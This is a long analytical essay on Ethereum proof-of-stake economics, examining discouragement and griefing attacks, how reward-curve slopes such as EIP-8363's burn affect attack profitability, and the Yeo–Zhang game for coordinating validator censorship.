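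The general calculation follows the same steps. Suppose the attack costs the victims a small fraction ε of their income, and a fraction n of the stake leaves. The yield recovers by pn, and departures stop when the victims' remaining loss equals kn:

ε − pn = kn, so n = ε / (k + p).

Everyone therefore gets back ε × p / (k + p). The coalition lost only ε/G, so it makes a profit if

p / (k + p) > 1 / G.

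This is the same as p > k / (G − 1). With G = 3 and k = 1, the coalition breaks even at p = 1/2, the slope of Ethereum's current curve, so any steeper curve would make the attack profitable.

Buterin's paper gives the supply curve as N = r^k, but the condition fits r = N^k, where k has the opposite meaning. A high k in r = N^k means that validators hardly respond to a lower yield, which protects the chain. In N = r^k, it means that they leave readily, and everyone recovers a share pk / (1 + pk) of the loss. The two formulas agree at k = 1, the case Buterin works out.

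The calculation also overstates the attacker's gain, because it applies the supply curve to all of the stake even though the coalition's half will stay. If only the other half can leave, a loss that drives out 1% of that half removes 0.5% of the total. The share recovered falls to p / (2k + p), and the break-even slope with G = 3 and k = 1 doubles to 1. On Ethereum's present curve, the coalition in the example would then lose 1% and get back 0.6%.

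Ethereum also fines validators for missing votes, which pushes G above 3 and makes an attack more attractive. A k below 1 would have the same effect, and k may be that low. On Elowsson's hypothetical supply curve, a fall in the yield from 2.94% to 2.34% drives out about a third of the stake, which implies a k of roughly 0.56. That lowers the break-even slope to about 0.56, barely above Ethereum's, even if the coalition's own stake stays. Nobody knows the real value of k, because validators don't announce the lowest yield they would accept.

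Concentrating the attack on a few victims doesn't drive out more stake than spreading it across all the other validators. If the coalition directs the same total damage at a tenth of them, each victim loses ten times as much and is about ten times as likely to leave, but there are only a tenth as many victims. The coalition could drive out more stake if it knew which validators were close to quitting, so Buterin recommends that validators stay anonymous.

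### Emptying the validator set

A small attack keeps the others away only while it continues, and the attacker pays for it the whole time. A total attack pushes the victims' income below zero until all of them leave, and the attacker can then stop. No validators are missing any more, so the attacker receives full rewards, and if p is above zero it earns more per coin than before.

Buterin describes a second motive. Suppose an attacker runs 51 of 100 validators and drives out the other 49. It can then gradually withdraw 50 of its own, leaving one validator as the whole set. At that point it can double-spend or censor transactions while risking only one deposit, instead of the 51 that a direct attack would have put at risk. The risk is lower only for attacks on blocks finalised after the other validators left. Earlier blocks still have the full validator set's signatures, so Buterin suggests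 treating this more as an attack on the chain's ability to keep running than on the safety of its past records.

A reward curve with a negative slope would make total attacks very unprofitable, because the yield would fall as validators left. But it would also make the amount staked unstable. If a few validators left for ordinary reasons, the lower yield would push out others, which would lower the yield again. In the formula for n above, the number of departures grows without limit as p approaches −k.

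Buterin also suggests letting each newcomer state the smallest validator set it is willing to join. Suppose there are 1,000 validators and five newcomers ask for at least 1,001, 1,003, 1,004, 1,004 and 1,006. The protocol can admit the first four, because the new total of 1,004 satisfies them all. The fifth has to wait, because adding it would bring the total to only 1,005. Honest validators who would be outnumbered if they returned one at a time could use this rule to return together once there were enough of them.

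Buterin also considers slowing withdrawals and having users abandon the attacker's chain. Slower withdrawals would make the attacker pay for longer, but the attacker might avoid the cost by credibly announcing the attack and letting others leave first.

### EIP-8363, a much steeper curve

EIP-8363, by pintail and colleagues, proposes burning part of validators' rewards to keep staking below half of all ether. The change would raise the slope of Ethereum's reward curve well above 1/2. On the present curve, the yield stays above about 1.5% even if the whole supply is staked, so nothing stops staking from growing if more and more holders find 1.5% acceptable. They calculate that in the worst case, where the queue to join stays full, the total staked could pass 70 million ether, or 55% of the supply, by January 2028.

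They argue that if a majority coalition of large staking companies took over consensus and excluded other validators, users could respond by moving to a version of the chain that removes the coalition's stake. This becomes harder when those companies hold most people's ether. Elowsson's *FAQ* on issuance makes a related argument about liquid staking tokens, which are tradable claims on staked ether. If one of them became too big to fail, the community might not be able to intervene against a majority attack. Pintail and colleagues add that customers who expect a rescue stop worrying about the risks their staking company takes, so the largest companies can grow further.

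The proposal is not due to take effect. In September, the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) recommended leaving it out of the Hegotá upgrade. All four contributors who graded it gave it the lowest grade, but the Foundation said they were not judging its merits. The Foundation considered issuance too important to settle while choosing features for an upgrade, and called for a broader process. *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025), the official list for Hegotá, now lists the proposal as declined for inclusion. The proposal is still the most detailed recent plan for a steeper curve, and its formula shows how a cap on staking affects the incentive to drive others out.

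The protocol would calculate rewards as it does now and then deduct a fraction b, which it would destroy:

b = (D / D_sat)^(3/2).

Here D is the amount staked and D_sat is 60.25 million ether, about half the supply. When a third of all ether is staked, D is two-thirds of D_sat and b is 0.54, so the yield from new issuance would fall from about 2.6% to 1.2%. When half the supply is staked, b reaches 1 and the yield from issuance reaches zero.

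Pintail and colleagues do not publish the slope p for this curve, but it follows from their formula. The net yield is proportional to

D^(−1/2) × (1 − b).

If D rises by 1%, the first factor falls by half a percent. The burn fraction b rises by 1.5% of itself, which lowers the second factor by 1.5 × b / (1 − b) percent. The slope is therefore

p = 1/2 + (3/2) × b / (1 − b).

With a third of the supply staked, the slope is about 2.3, counting only newly issued ether. Including fees and MEV at the level pintail and colleagues report lowers it to about 2.1.

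The table compares three curves, again for new issuance only. Elowsson's tempered curve divides today's rewards by 1 + D/33.6 million.

| Ether staked | Slope of present curve | Slope of tempered curve | Slope under EIP-8363 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 30 million | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 40 million | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 48 million | 0.5 | 1.1 | 4.2 |

A critic in the discussion of EIP-8363 got matching figures of 2.13 for 39 million ether and 4.19 for 48 million. The critic worried that investors would find their income much harder to forecast, but the same numbers also measure how much a validator gains when others leave.

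Pintail and colleagues would phase in the cut over 18 months by doubling the basic reward at the start and then gradually returning it to its present level. This would protect validators from a sudden loss of income. The steeper slope would still apply from the start, because doubling the yield at every level of staking leaves the percentage changes between levels the same.

### What the steeper slope does to an attack

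The coalition in the earlier example has half of the stake and gives up 1% of its income to cost the others 3%. With k = 1 and a slope of 2.3, everyone recovers 2.1% under Buterin's formula, so the coalition gains 1.1% overall. If the coalition's own stake stays, the recovery is 1.6% and the gain is 0.6%, so the attack is now profitable on either calculation. If a total attack drove out the other half of the stake, the coalition's income from issuance would rise by 150%, compared with 41% on the present curve.

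The burn would also raise the griefing factor. The protocol would charge the deduction whether or not a validator performed its duty, so a validator whose vote goes missing would lose the full reward, as it does today. The coalition's loss would shrink, because the collective penalty would now reduce a smaller net reward. For a coalition with half of the stake that censors very few votes, and leaving out fines,

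G = 1 + 2 / (1 − b).

This is 3 without a burn and about 5.4 with one when a third of all ether is staked. With the burn, leaving out 1% of the votes would still cost the coalition 1% of its income, but the others would lose 5.4%, and more of them would leave. The coalition's net gain would rise from 0.6% to 1.9%.

These percentages apply to a small income. A coalition with 20 million ether would earn about 240,000 ether a year from issuance under the new curve, so a gain of 1.9% is worth about 4,500 ether. A 0.03% fall in the price of ether would cost the coalition more than that. Larger attacks could earn more but would be easier to notice. Elowsson says that a small attack may earn very little even when it meets the condition for profit, and that the prospect of users intervening makes it a poor risk.

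A coalition that drives other validators out reduces the amount of stake, and with it the fraction that each remaining validator has to pay through the burn. The proposal's discussion of security doesn't cover this effect. Pintail and colleagues write that the burn "introduces no new griefing or discrimination vector", because every validator pays the same fraction and no coalition can move its share of the burn onto others. They also note that the difference in income between performing a duty and missing it stays the same. Both points are correct when the amount of stake is fixed.

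### Cartels and large operators

A slope above 1 means that the protocol pays out less in total as more people stake. Stakers could then collectively earn more by staking less. Total issuance under EIP-8363 would be highest with about 20% of the supply staked. If staking fell from a third of the supply to that level, stakers as a group would receive about 27% more new ether each year while locking up 40% less.

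In a proposal for a tempered curve, Elowsson warns that this could support a cartel. Staking companies could agree to reduce their stake and then use modest discouragement attacks against "strikebreakers" who kept theirs. They could also tell the community that they were only stopping a few operators from lowering everyone's rewards, which might make users less willing to intervene. Elowsson considers a slope a little above 1 acceptable. The tempered curve's slope stays below 1.3 even with 120 million ether staked. The slope under EIP-8363 passes 1.3 at about 30 million and grows without bound as the yield approaches zero.

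For this reason, Elowsson prefers a curve that declines smoothly and always leaves some positive yield (*Practical endgame on issuance policy*). If half of all ether were staked, Elowsson would still issue at least 0.1% of the supply each year, enough for a yield of about 0.2%, while EIP-8363 would issue nothing.

Pintail and colleagues reply that cartels are a problem for designs that adjust the yield to hit a target amount of stake. They argue that a cartel can't manipulate a fixed curve this way, since the burn depends only on the total amount staked and applies to everyone equally. But a cartel would try to change that total. A fixed curve does avoid the extreme case in Buterin's table, where the protocol raises rewards without limit until the stake returns to its target. It still pays the remaining validators more when others leave, and this effect would be much stronger under EIP-8363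 than under the present curve.

They also argue that the new curve would discourage large operators from growing. An operator with a share s of the stake gains nothing from adding more when s × p reaches 1, because the lower yield on its existing stake cancels the income from the new stake. For an operator with half of the stake, this happens at p = 2, when about 31% of all ether is staked. But the same slope also makes its rivals' departure more valuable. At that point, the operator's income would rise by 2% for every 1% of the total stake that its rivals withdrew.

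One commenter in the discussion doubted that large operators would limit their size, because most of them stake other people's ether. A company that turned customers away would lose them to competitors, so the yield would fall anyway and the company would earn a smaller share of the rewards. The same competition would make a cartel hard to sustain, since each member could accept customers the others refused. It does less to prevent discouragement attacks, because a company could attack its rivals while still accepting new deposits.

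### Home validators and the cost of driving them out

Critics of the proposal worried most about solo stakers, people who run validators at home with their own ether. Their costs are mostly fixed, so a lower yield leaves them less room to absorb an attack. In one critic's example, a home validator stakes 32 ether at a price of $1,900 each and pays $500 a year for hardware and electricity, or 0.82% of its stake. The critic calculates that with 39 million ether staked, the validator's total yield, including fees and MEV, would fall from 2.86% to 1.48%, and its margin before tax from about 2.04% to 0.65%.

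An attacker would therefore have to do much less to make such a validator unprofitable. The validator would still lose the full pre-burn amount of each reward it missed. Today a censoring majority would have to deny this home validator about three-quarters of its issuance rewards to wipe out its profit. After the change, denying it a quarter would be enough, even without counting fines.

Pintail and colleagues acknowledge the same effect for validators that go offline. With a third of the supply staked, a validator would take about 3.8 times as long as it does now to earn back the loss from an outage. After missing a day of votes, it would need nearly three days of normal income to recover, compared with less than one day now. Since the protocol can't distinguish censorship from an outage, censored validators would face the same delay.

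Pintail and colleagues cite three studies that conflict with their own view of who would leave first. Eloranta and Helminen found that large pools earn 12% more than small ones on average, and that this advantage would grow to between 13% and 15% under the cuts they modelled. Arnold and colleagues predicted that lower issuance would crowd out solo stakers. Zhu, Korinek and Duckworth interviewed eight groups of stakers and found that solo stakers were the most vulnerable to changes in the curve, while people who delegate their stake to companies were less sensitive.

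The proposal's authors answer that people who delegate pay fees of 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points and also bear the risk that the company fails, so many of them may leave before solo stakers do. Fixed costs also matter less to anyone with a larger deposit, since the same $500 is 0.82% of 32 ether but only 0.21% of 128 ether. In a reply to the critic, one of the authors agreed that home validators with a single 32-ether deposit would be among the first to leave, and said that nobody has a reliable estimate of how much solo stake they hold.

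That estimate would also help predict the effect of a discouragement attack. If small home validators leave first, the remaining stake belongs to fewer operators, and a later coalition needs fewer members to reach a majority. The same fall in total stake makes the validator set more diverse if customers of large companies leave first.

The critic asked for a minimum yield that the burn could never reduce, and the author was open to a low one, perhaps declining to zero over time. A fixed minimum would also weaken the incentive to drive others out. The slope of issuance would be zero wherever the minimum applied, so a coalition would gain no extra issuance per coin until enough stake had left for the yield to rise above the minimum.

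## How small stakes can cut others' rewards in Ethereum

Each Ethereum proposer decides which votes go into its block. A company with 20% of the stake proposes about a fifth of all blocks, and it can cut its rivals' rewards by leaving their votes out of those blocks, without needing a majority or any partners. How much its rivals lose and how much the company gives up depend on how Ethereum pays for each validator duty.

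### What each duty pays

Edgington (2026), in *Part 3*, of the eth2book.info handbook, lists the weights that divide a validator's long-run reward into 64 units.

| Duty | Units | Share of reward | Time allowed for a block to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source vote | 14 | 21.9% | 5 slots |
| Target vote | 26 | 40.6% | At least 32 slots |
| Head vote | 14 | 21.9% | 1 slot |
| Sync committee | 2 | 3.1% | 1 slot |
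| Proposing blocks | 8 | 12.5% | – |

The proposer's 8 units are one-seventh of the other 56, and the protocol applies this ratio to each duty separately. An attestation with all three votes correct and on time earns its validator 54 units and the proposer 7.7. A proposer that leaves the attestation out loses those 7.7 units, so it has a reason to include everyone's votes. But the payment is much smaller than the harm it is meant to prevent, especially for one duty.

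### Leaving out sync committee signatures

Suppose a sync committee member earns 7 coins for a signature, and the proposer who records it earns 1. If the proposer omits the signature, the member doesn't get the 7 coins and also pays a fine of 7, because Ethereum fines absent committee members as much as it pays those who sign. The proposer gives up 1 coin and the member loses 14, so the griefing factor G is 14.

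Half of this factor comes from the fine. Ethereum's designers considered only fining absent members and never paying those who signed. According to eth2book.info, they chose to combine fines and payments partly because a member's participation also depends on the next proposer.

Elowsson warns in *Properties of issuance level* that some plans to lower issuance would make the imbalance worse. If Ethereum tripled the fine and left the reward unchanged, the member would lose 7 + 21 coins and G would be 28. If the proposer earned nothing for recording signatures, G would be infinite. A deduction that every validator pays regardless of its performance, like the burn in EIP-8363, leaves G at 14.

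### Ordinary votes are harder to suppress

If one proposer leaves out an attestation, a later proposer can usually still include it. Only the head vote is certain to miss its deadline, and Ethereum does not penalize validators for missing head votes, so the victim loses only the 14-unit reward for that vote. The proposer who left out the attestation gives up 7.7 units, and the next block's proposer collects 5.7 of them for including the source and target votes.

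An attacker who also proposes the next block gets the 5.7 units back, so it loses only 2 units while the victim loses 14. These figures exclude the effect of lower participation on everyone's head votes.

To make a victim miss the source vote as well, the attacker has to propose five blocks in a row, and it needs a sixth to collect the payment for the late target vote. An attacker with 20% of the stake has a 0.03% chance of getting any particular five slots in a row. Ethereum has 7,200 slots a day, so this would happen about twice a day. With 1% of the stake, it would happen less than once in a thousand years.

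### Withholding one's own votes

An attacker can also reduce a proposer's income by withholding its attestations and including them later in a block of its own. It is fined for a late source vote unless it proposes one of the blocks two to five slots later. It proposes at least one of those four blocks 59% of the time with 20% of the stake, and 4% of the time with 1%.

Suppose an attacker with a fraction a of the stake withholds all its votes in one slot. The table shows the change in rewards, in units.

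| Effect | Attacker | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| The withheld head votes arrive too late | −14a | |
| The next proposer has fewer votes to record | | −54a/7 |
| The attacker records its own source and target votes | +40a/7 | |
| Lower participation reduces the reward for other head votes | | −14a(1 − a) |
| Total | −8.29a | −(21.71a − 14a²) |

Dividing the second total by the first gives

G ≈ 2.62 − 1.69a.

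For an attacker with 20% of the stake, G is about 2.3. The true figure is somewhat lower for an attacker who withholds votes only occasionally. Ethereum measures participation over a whole epoch, so withholding votes also reduces what the attacker earns for its head votes in other slots.

During an inactivity leak, Ethereum pays nothing for attestations, so the attacker no longer loses 14a units by voting late. The next proposer still loses its payment, so G is infinite. An attacker who then records its own votes profits by 5.7a units.

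Elowsson points out that a rule meant partly to prevent discouragement attacks created a new one. *Properties of issuance offsets and increased penalties under low/zero/negative issuance policies*, a 2026 post, lists both this attack and the sync committee attack as still possible. Leaks are rare, which limits the profit from withholding votes, but a proposer can leave out sync committee signatures at any time.

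### When harming others pays

Causing a large loss for each coin given up doesn't by itself put an attacker ahead. A small attacker bears its whole cost alone, while the damage may be spread over many rivals. If the attack costs the attacker L in total, it costs the others G × L. As a fraction of income, the attacker loses less than the others do when

L / a < G × L / (1 − a), or a > 1 / (1 + G).

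With G at 14, this happens above 6.7% of the stake. For withheld votes outside a leak, it happens only above about a third.

To gain in absolute terms, the attacker also needs some of its rivals to stop staking. The condition for a coalition with half of the stake extends to an attacker of any size. As before, p and k are the slopes of the reward and supply curves, and ε is the fraction of income the others lose. If a fraction n of their stake leaves, the yield rises by p(1 − a)n, and departures stop when

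ε − p(1 − a)n = kn.

The attacker profits if the rise in the yield exceeds its own percentage loss. Substituting G for the ratio of the two sides' total losses gives

a(1 + G) > 1 + k/p.

On Ethereum's current reward curve, with p = 1/2 and k = 1, an attacker who leaves out sync committee signatures needs more than 20% of the stake to profit. With the steeper slope of 2.3 under EIP-8363, about 10% would be enough. Withholding votes outside a leak is unprofitable at any stake size on the current curve, because the left-hand side never reaches 3. In *Reward curve with tempered issuance*, Elowsson likewise finds that a steeper curve lowers the share an attacker needs.

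The profit is tiny even when the condition holds. Suppose an attacker with 30% of the stake, or about 12 million ether, leaves out all other validators' sync committee signatures. The attacker loses 0.31% of its issuance income, and the others lose 1.9% of theirs. Enough of the others then leave to raise the yield by 0.49%, so the attacker's net gain is about 0.17%, or roughly 540 ether a year. A staking company would pass most of that on to its customers.

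The attack would also be easy to notice. Each block shows which committee members' signatures it contains, so anyone could count how often a company left out its rivals. Elowsson thinks such small attacks are not worth the risk, but would still fix the payments. In Elowsson's view, a system that relies on its users to punish minor offences partly replaces proof of stake with social agreement, which Ethereum should reserve for attacks by a majority.

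### Would customers move to the attacker?

A staking company that cuts its rivals' rewards could also gain by attracting their customers. Most people who stake through a company can compare yields, and the attacker's would look better. Customers can switch companies and keep staking, so the attacker could benefit even if the total stake and the reward curve stayed the same.

If a company with 20% of the stake leaves out the sync committee signatures of another company of the same size, the victim loses 1.25% of its issuance income and the attacker loses only 0.09%. At a yield of 2.6%, the victim's customers would earn 2.57% before fees. This 0.03 percentage point difference is small compared with staking companies' fees, which range from 0.2 to 0.8 points. Customers who left might also choose an uninvolved third company, which would have lost nothing and would pay slightly more than the attacker.

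Some evidence suggests that a staking company's performance affects demand for its product. In *Your Loss is My Gain*, Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2026) studied six liquid staking tokens over the first 1,000 days of proof of stake on Ethereum. They compared each company's staking return with the change in its token's price, measured in ether, over the next 180 days. The correlation was positive for all six, ranging from 0.112 for Mantle to 0.645 for Coinbase. For Lido, the largest, it was 0.391.

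This doesn't show that customers move to the company with the highest yield. Many liquid staking tokens accumulate rewards in their price, so a higher return raises the price even if nobody pays attention to yields. Yang and colleagues also compared each company with itself over time, not with its competitors, and measured token prices instead of deposits.

Another way to harm a rival is to influence who proposes future blocks. Ethereum picks proposers using random values that current proposers contribute, so a proposer can affect the draw by giving up a block. Earlier research had found that an attacker with 20% of the stake could use this to raise its own share of blocks to 20.68%, or to 20.96% if it also displaced other blocks. Yang and colleagues instead trained a program to hurt a particular rival. In simulations, an attacker with 20% of the stake cut the blocks of a company with the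 same stake by about 8.3%.

Losing 8.3% of its blocks would cost the company only about 1.5% of its total income, including fees and MEV, because most of a validator's income comes from attestations. Yang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could profit by betting on a fall in the victim's token. In their simulations, the bet succeeded more than half the time for three of the tokens. But they assumed that the token's price would respond to an attack as strongly as the historical correlation implies, which nobody has tested.

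### Putting honest votes on a losing branch

Validators also lose rewards if they vote for a branch that the network later abandons. Zhang and colleagues found a way to cause this repeatedly, which they called the staircase attack. The attacker withholds a block containing enough votes to justify a checkpoint, and releases it halfway through the next epoch. Honest validators' software then switches to the attacker's branch, and their votes from the first half of the epoch no longer count.

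The attack requires 29.6% of the stake. In each epoch, half of the honest validators pay penalties, while the attacker's validators pay none. Ethereum assigns validators to new slots every epoch, so all honest validators are affected over time. In one-day simulations with 1,000 validators, an attacker with this much stake reduced honest validators' attestation income to zero, and an attacker with a third of the stake made them lose money.

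The original version of the attack could not run continuously on the real Ethereum network because each block had room for only 128 combined attestations, too few for a network of 900,000 validators. It would have worked if there were fewer than 16,384 validators or if each block could hold 2,048 combined attestations.

Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a version of the attack for the larger network. With 33% of the stake, the attacker would have an 80.25% chance of continuing the attack from one epoch to the next, so it would last about five epochs on average, or half an hour. They calculated that honest validators would earn 28.9% of their fair share of attestation rewards.

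The Ethereum Foundation received a report of the problem in April 2023, and developers added a fix in the Deneb upgrade of March 2024. The fix greatly reduces the attack's effect but doesn't prevent it. *Staircase Attack-II in Ethereum PoS* describes a variant that gets around the fix but is much harder to repeat. The attacker has to propose the first block in two consecutive epochs, which has a probability of 1/9 for an attacker with a third of the stake. If the attack succeeds, every honest validator pays penalties for the affected epochs.

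In *BunnyFinder*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this variant by running 9,354 possible attacks on a private copy of Ethereum. They also found a form of selfish mining that was profitable with only 13.4% of the stake, but they found it on an older version of the software. Another attack worked on recent versions but cost the attacker money. They report that in the most effective form of this attack, the attacker lost 5.1% and honest validators lost 19.9%. If the attacker had a third of the stake, that would be a griefing factor of about 8.

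### Threatening to leave votes out

A proposer may be able to profit from the threat of exclusion alone. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposer who wants to replace the block before its own and collect that block's MEV. The proposer announces that it will record only votes against the earlier block. Any validator that ignores the threat may lose its head reward, about a quarter of what it earns for an attestation.

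Consider one voter who cares only about income.

1. If most others obey, the earlier block drops out, and only those who voted against it earn the head reward.
2. If most others refuse, the earlier block survives. Those who obeyed voted for the wrong head and earn nothing for it, but the proposer leaves out everyone else's votes, so they earn nothing for it either.

A validator therefore never earns less by obeying the threat than by refusing, and it earns more if the attack succeeds. A single validator with the minimum deposit can make the threat whenever it is its turn to propose a block. Sarenche and colleagues estimate that a successful attack would earn the attacker 56% more than a normal block, an extra 0.071 ether (about €170 in October 2024). The earlier proposer would lose its block.

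This resembles Miller's feather-fork threat in Bitcoin, but here the voters can avoid a loss by obeying. The attack works only if most voters care only about income, hear about the threat and believe it. They may not believe it, because a proposer who carried out the threat against many voters would give up most of its own payment for recording votes.

If all the voters expect each other to refuse, none of them gains by obeying. Sarenche and colleagues show that an attacker who controls several proposers can stop voters from escaping the attack this way. They also describe a longer chain of threats that could replace many blocks, but they don't consider it practical if enough voters coordinate, as validators run by the same company could.

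The proposed solution is to stop letting the next proposer decide which votes earn the head reward. Validators assigned to the next slot would sign the votes they had received in time, and a vote would earn the reward if more than half of those validators signed it. An attacker would then need to control a large part of the next slot's voters instead of a single proposer. A practical version would make blocks about 14% larger.

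### Late and missing blocks

A proposer can make other validators lose their head rewards without leaving out any votes, by publishing its block late. Validators normally vote within four seconds of the start of a slot. Those who haven't received the block by then vote for the one before it, and they lose the head reward if the late block is accepted.

*Timing the Head in Ethereum PoS*, a 2026 forum post, describes experiments in which late blocks reduced honest validators' rewards by 15.06% on average. This is a severe case, because the validators lost more than half of what they normally earn from head votes. The post proposes a partial reward for votes that name a recent block instead of the newest one, which reduced the loss to 4.71%.

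A commenter replied that real proposers would not go that far. They do delay their blocks to collect higher bids from the specialists who assemble them. But a block with too few votes may be replaced, and its proposer would then lose everything. The post's author answered that the next honest proposer replaces a late block only if it has votes from fewer than 20% of the validators assigned to that slot. A proposer could therefore cost many validators their head rewards with little risk to itself, even if it only wanted a better price for its block.

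An attacker gains more if the previous proposer's block never arrives, because it can include the votes and some of the transactions meant for that block in its own. In *Routing Attacks in Ethereum PoS*, Doumanidis and Apostolaki estimate that cutting the previous proposer's internet connection just before the attacker's turn would raise the attacker's MEV by 44.5% on average and its reward for proposing by up to 453.6%.

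Doumanidis and Apostolaki also calculated the losses from disconnecting many validators for two hours. Cutting off 20% of the stake would cost validators 214 ether. Cutting off 35% would start an inactivity leak and cost them about 287 ether, including 115 lost by validators who were still connected. They reported their findings to the Ethereum Foundation and proposed countermeasures for operators and developers. Better-balanced rewards alone would not prevent this attack, because an attacker can disconnect validators without holding any stake, and so without having any rewards to lose.

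## An open invitation to censor: the Yeo–Zhang game

A single proposer can leave out some votes, but permanently excluding validators takes a majority, whose members have to find each other and agree on whom to exclude. Yeo and Zhang argue that one public message is enough to coordinate them, even when thousands of strangers maintain the chain. In their game, whoever posts the message benefits, and everyone who reads it does better by responding than by ignoring it, although most of them would be better off if nobody had posted it.

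### How the invitation works

The message can appear in any place where all validators can read and write. The most convenient place is the blockchain itself, in the form of a smart contract, a program stored on the chain that runs automatically. The attack then has four steps:

1. One validator, the initiator, posts the contract and declares its own voting power.
2. The others decide whether to respond, without knowing what anyone else will do. Those who respond declare their voting power too.
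3. The contract puts the responders in random order and admits them one at a time until the coalition is big enough. If too few respond before a deadline, it cancels the attack.
4. The members start ignoring everyone else, including responders who didn't get in.

Nobody pays a bribe, and validators don't need to know each other. Yeo and Zhang make four assumptions:

- **Power threshold:** A group with more than a share t of the voting power can run the chain alone. Because t is at least one half, two separate groups can't both do so.
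- **Random order:** Nobody can predict or control the order in which the contract considers responders.
- **No big player:** No validator has more than 1 − t of the power, so the others can always reach t without it.
- **Detection threshold:** Everyone knows a number η. If the coalition excludes η or more validators, people notice, and the coin's price falls so far that the attack loses money. If it excludes fewer, nobody notices and the price stays the same.

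The detection threshold sets a minimum size for the coalition. With ten validators and η = 3, the coalition can exclude at most two, so it needs eight members even though six would be a majority. The rule is wrong in Yeo and Zhang's pseudocode, which admits responders only while the coalition would exclude fewer than η validators, and so would never admit anyone. In Jiang and colleagues' correct version, the contract admits responders until the coalition has both enough power and enough members.

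### Why it pays to respond

The game assumes that the total reward is fixed. If the attack succeeds, a validator with power v in a coalition with total power V earns v/V on average, and validators outside the coalition earn nothing. If the attack fails, every validator earns a reward equal to its own power.

Take ten equal validators, with t at one half and no concern about detection. The contract closes when it has five members, each of whom then earns 0.2 instead of 0.1. (A real coalition would need a sixth member, since the other five could otherwise match it, but this changes the figures only slightly.)

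Suppose one validator expects all the others to respond. If it responds too, nine responders compete for four places, so it has a 4/9 chance of earning 0.2, or 0.089 on average. If it refuses, the other eight fill the four places anyway and it earns nothing.

A validator doesn't gain by lying about its power either. If it claims to have only 0.05, its chance of getting in stays the same, because that depends on who comes before it. But the contract admits one member too many, so each member earns 0.167 instead of 0.2. If it claims to have 0.4, the contract may close before the coalition has a real majority, in which case the attack fails. The validator's average income falls to 0.074 if it understates its power and 0.056 if it overstates it.

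Responding truthfully is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no validator can do better by responding differently if everyone else responds truthfully. This result matters most in proof of work, where outsiders can't easily check a miner's power. In proof of stake, the contract could look up each validator's deposit.

The initiator always has a place in the coalition, so it earns v/V, which is more than v. It therefore gains by posting the invitation if the others will respond. Yeo and Zhang conclude that posting and responding form a subgame perfect equilibrium. Each choice is the best one at the moment the validator makes it, so the plan doesn't rely on empty threats.

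They also call joining a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. Their theorem doesn't prove this, but their payoffs imply the weaker claim that responding is never worse than refusing, and sometimes better. Whatever the random order, a validator's response makes no difference if the contract closes before reaching that validator. If the contract does reach it, the validator earns v or v/V by responding, and v or nothing by refusing.

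This argument doesn't need the assumption that there is no big player, since a validator too large to leave out would be in every successful coalition. It doesn't extend to reporting one's power honestly, because understating it can keep the attack from closing too early if someone else has exaggerated theirs.

### The initiator gains what the responders lose

The initiator's advantage depends on how many validators the coalition excludes.

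| Excluded, out of ten | Initiator's income | Average income of a responder |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.200 | 0.089 |
| Four | 0.167 | 0.093 |
| Two | 0.125 | 0.097 |
| None | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The total is 1 in every row. When the coalition excludes five, the nine responders lose 0.011 each on average, which adds up to the initiator's gain of 0.1. Yeo and Zhang say that a responder could end up worse off than without the attack, depending on its chance of getting in. With equal validators, it always does. If m of n validators form the coalition, a responder expects

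(m − 1) / (n − 1) × 1/m,

which is less than 1/n whenever m is less than n.

The average loss almost disappears when there are many validators. With 1,000 equal validators and a coalition of 501, a responder's expected income falls by only 0.1%. But the responder has about an even chance of doubling its income or losing all of it, so a validator with bills to pay would rather keep its steady income.

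Yeo and Zhang call this a "tragedy of the commons", a term that usually describes people who each gain by using more of a shared resource until they ruin it for everyone, as when herders put too many animals on one pasture. In this game, the total payoff stays the same and the initiator ends up richer, so the attack is more like a lottery that everyone has to enter and the organizer always wins. If all ten validators were equally likely to post the invitation first, each would expect to earn 0.1, the same as with no attack.

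The responders lose on average only because the invitation is open to everyone. If six validators agreed privately to exclude the other four, each would earn 0.167 and none would risk being left out. An open invitation makes it easier to find members, but most of them can expect to earn less than they would under a private agreement.

The name fits better if the attack also damages trust in the chain, an effect Yeo and Zhang mention but leave out of the payoffs. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, explains why small miners might ignore this damage. The attacker in the paper bribes miners to join an attack that would make the coin worthless. A miner cares about how much its own participation adds to the danger, which is very little for a small miner.

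Suppose a miner with 1% of the power expects to earn 100 more coins, and joining the attack would make it one percentage point more likely to succeed. Joining would cost this miner 1 coin of expected future income and all miners together 100 coins, so the others would bear 99% of the loss. If the miner is certain that the attack will succeed anyway, joining costs it no future income. A validator in the Yeo–Zhang equilibrium is in that position because it expects everyone else to respond. Fear of a price crash would therefore not stop it from responding, even if it would much prefer that the attack never happened.

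### Nobody responding is also an equilibrium

If nobody else responds, one validator's response can't bring the coalition up to five members, so the attack fails and the validator earns 0.1 whether or not it responds. Universal silence is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and it pays each potential responder more than the 0.089 they get when everyone joins. Yeo and Zhang acknowledge that their game may have other equilibria and suggest comparing them.

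Mining also has more than one equilibrium, as Kroll and colleagues argued. Biais, Bisière and colleagues (2018) prove in *The blockchain folk theorem* that in one equilibrium, all miners abandon the longest chain when they see some arbitrary public signal, although miners as a group do best by staying on that chain. An invitation to censor could serve as the signal, but the theory doesn't imply that miners would treat it as one.

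Biais and colleagues also find that miners can have a reason not to follow the majority. Miners can't spend new coins immediately (Bitcoin makes them wait 100 blocks), so those who have recently earned coins on one branch have a reason to keep mining it. In their model, a minority can end up mining its own branch indefinitely. Excluded miners might do the same instead of giving up, and users would then have to choose between two chains.

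Silence is fragile in the Yeo–Zhang game because responding costs nothing and might help, but a small cost changes that. Suppose responding costs a validator 0.01, a tenth of its normal income, because some customers leave when they see its name on the list. Responding is then worthwhile only if the validator thinks the chance that enough others will respond is at least 11%. If everyone believes the chance is lower, nobody responds, and their belief proves correct.

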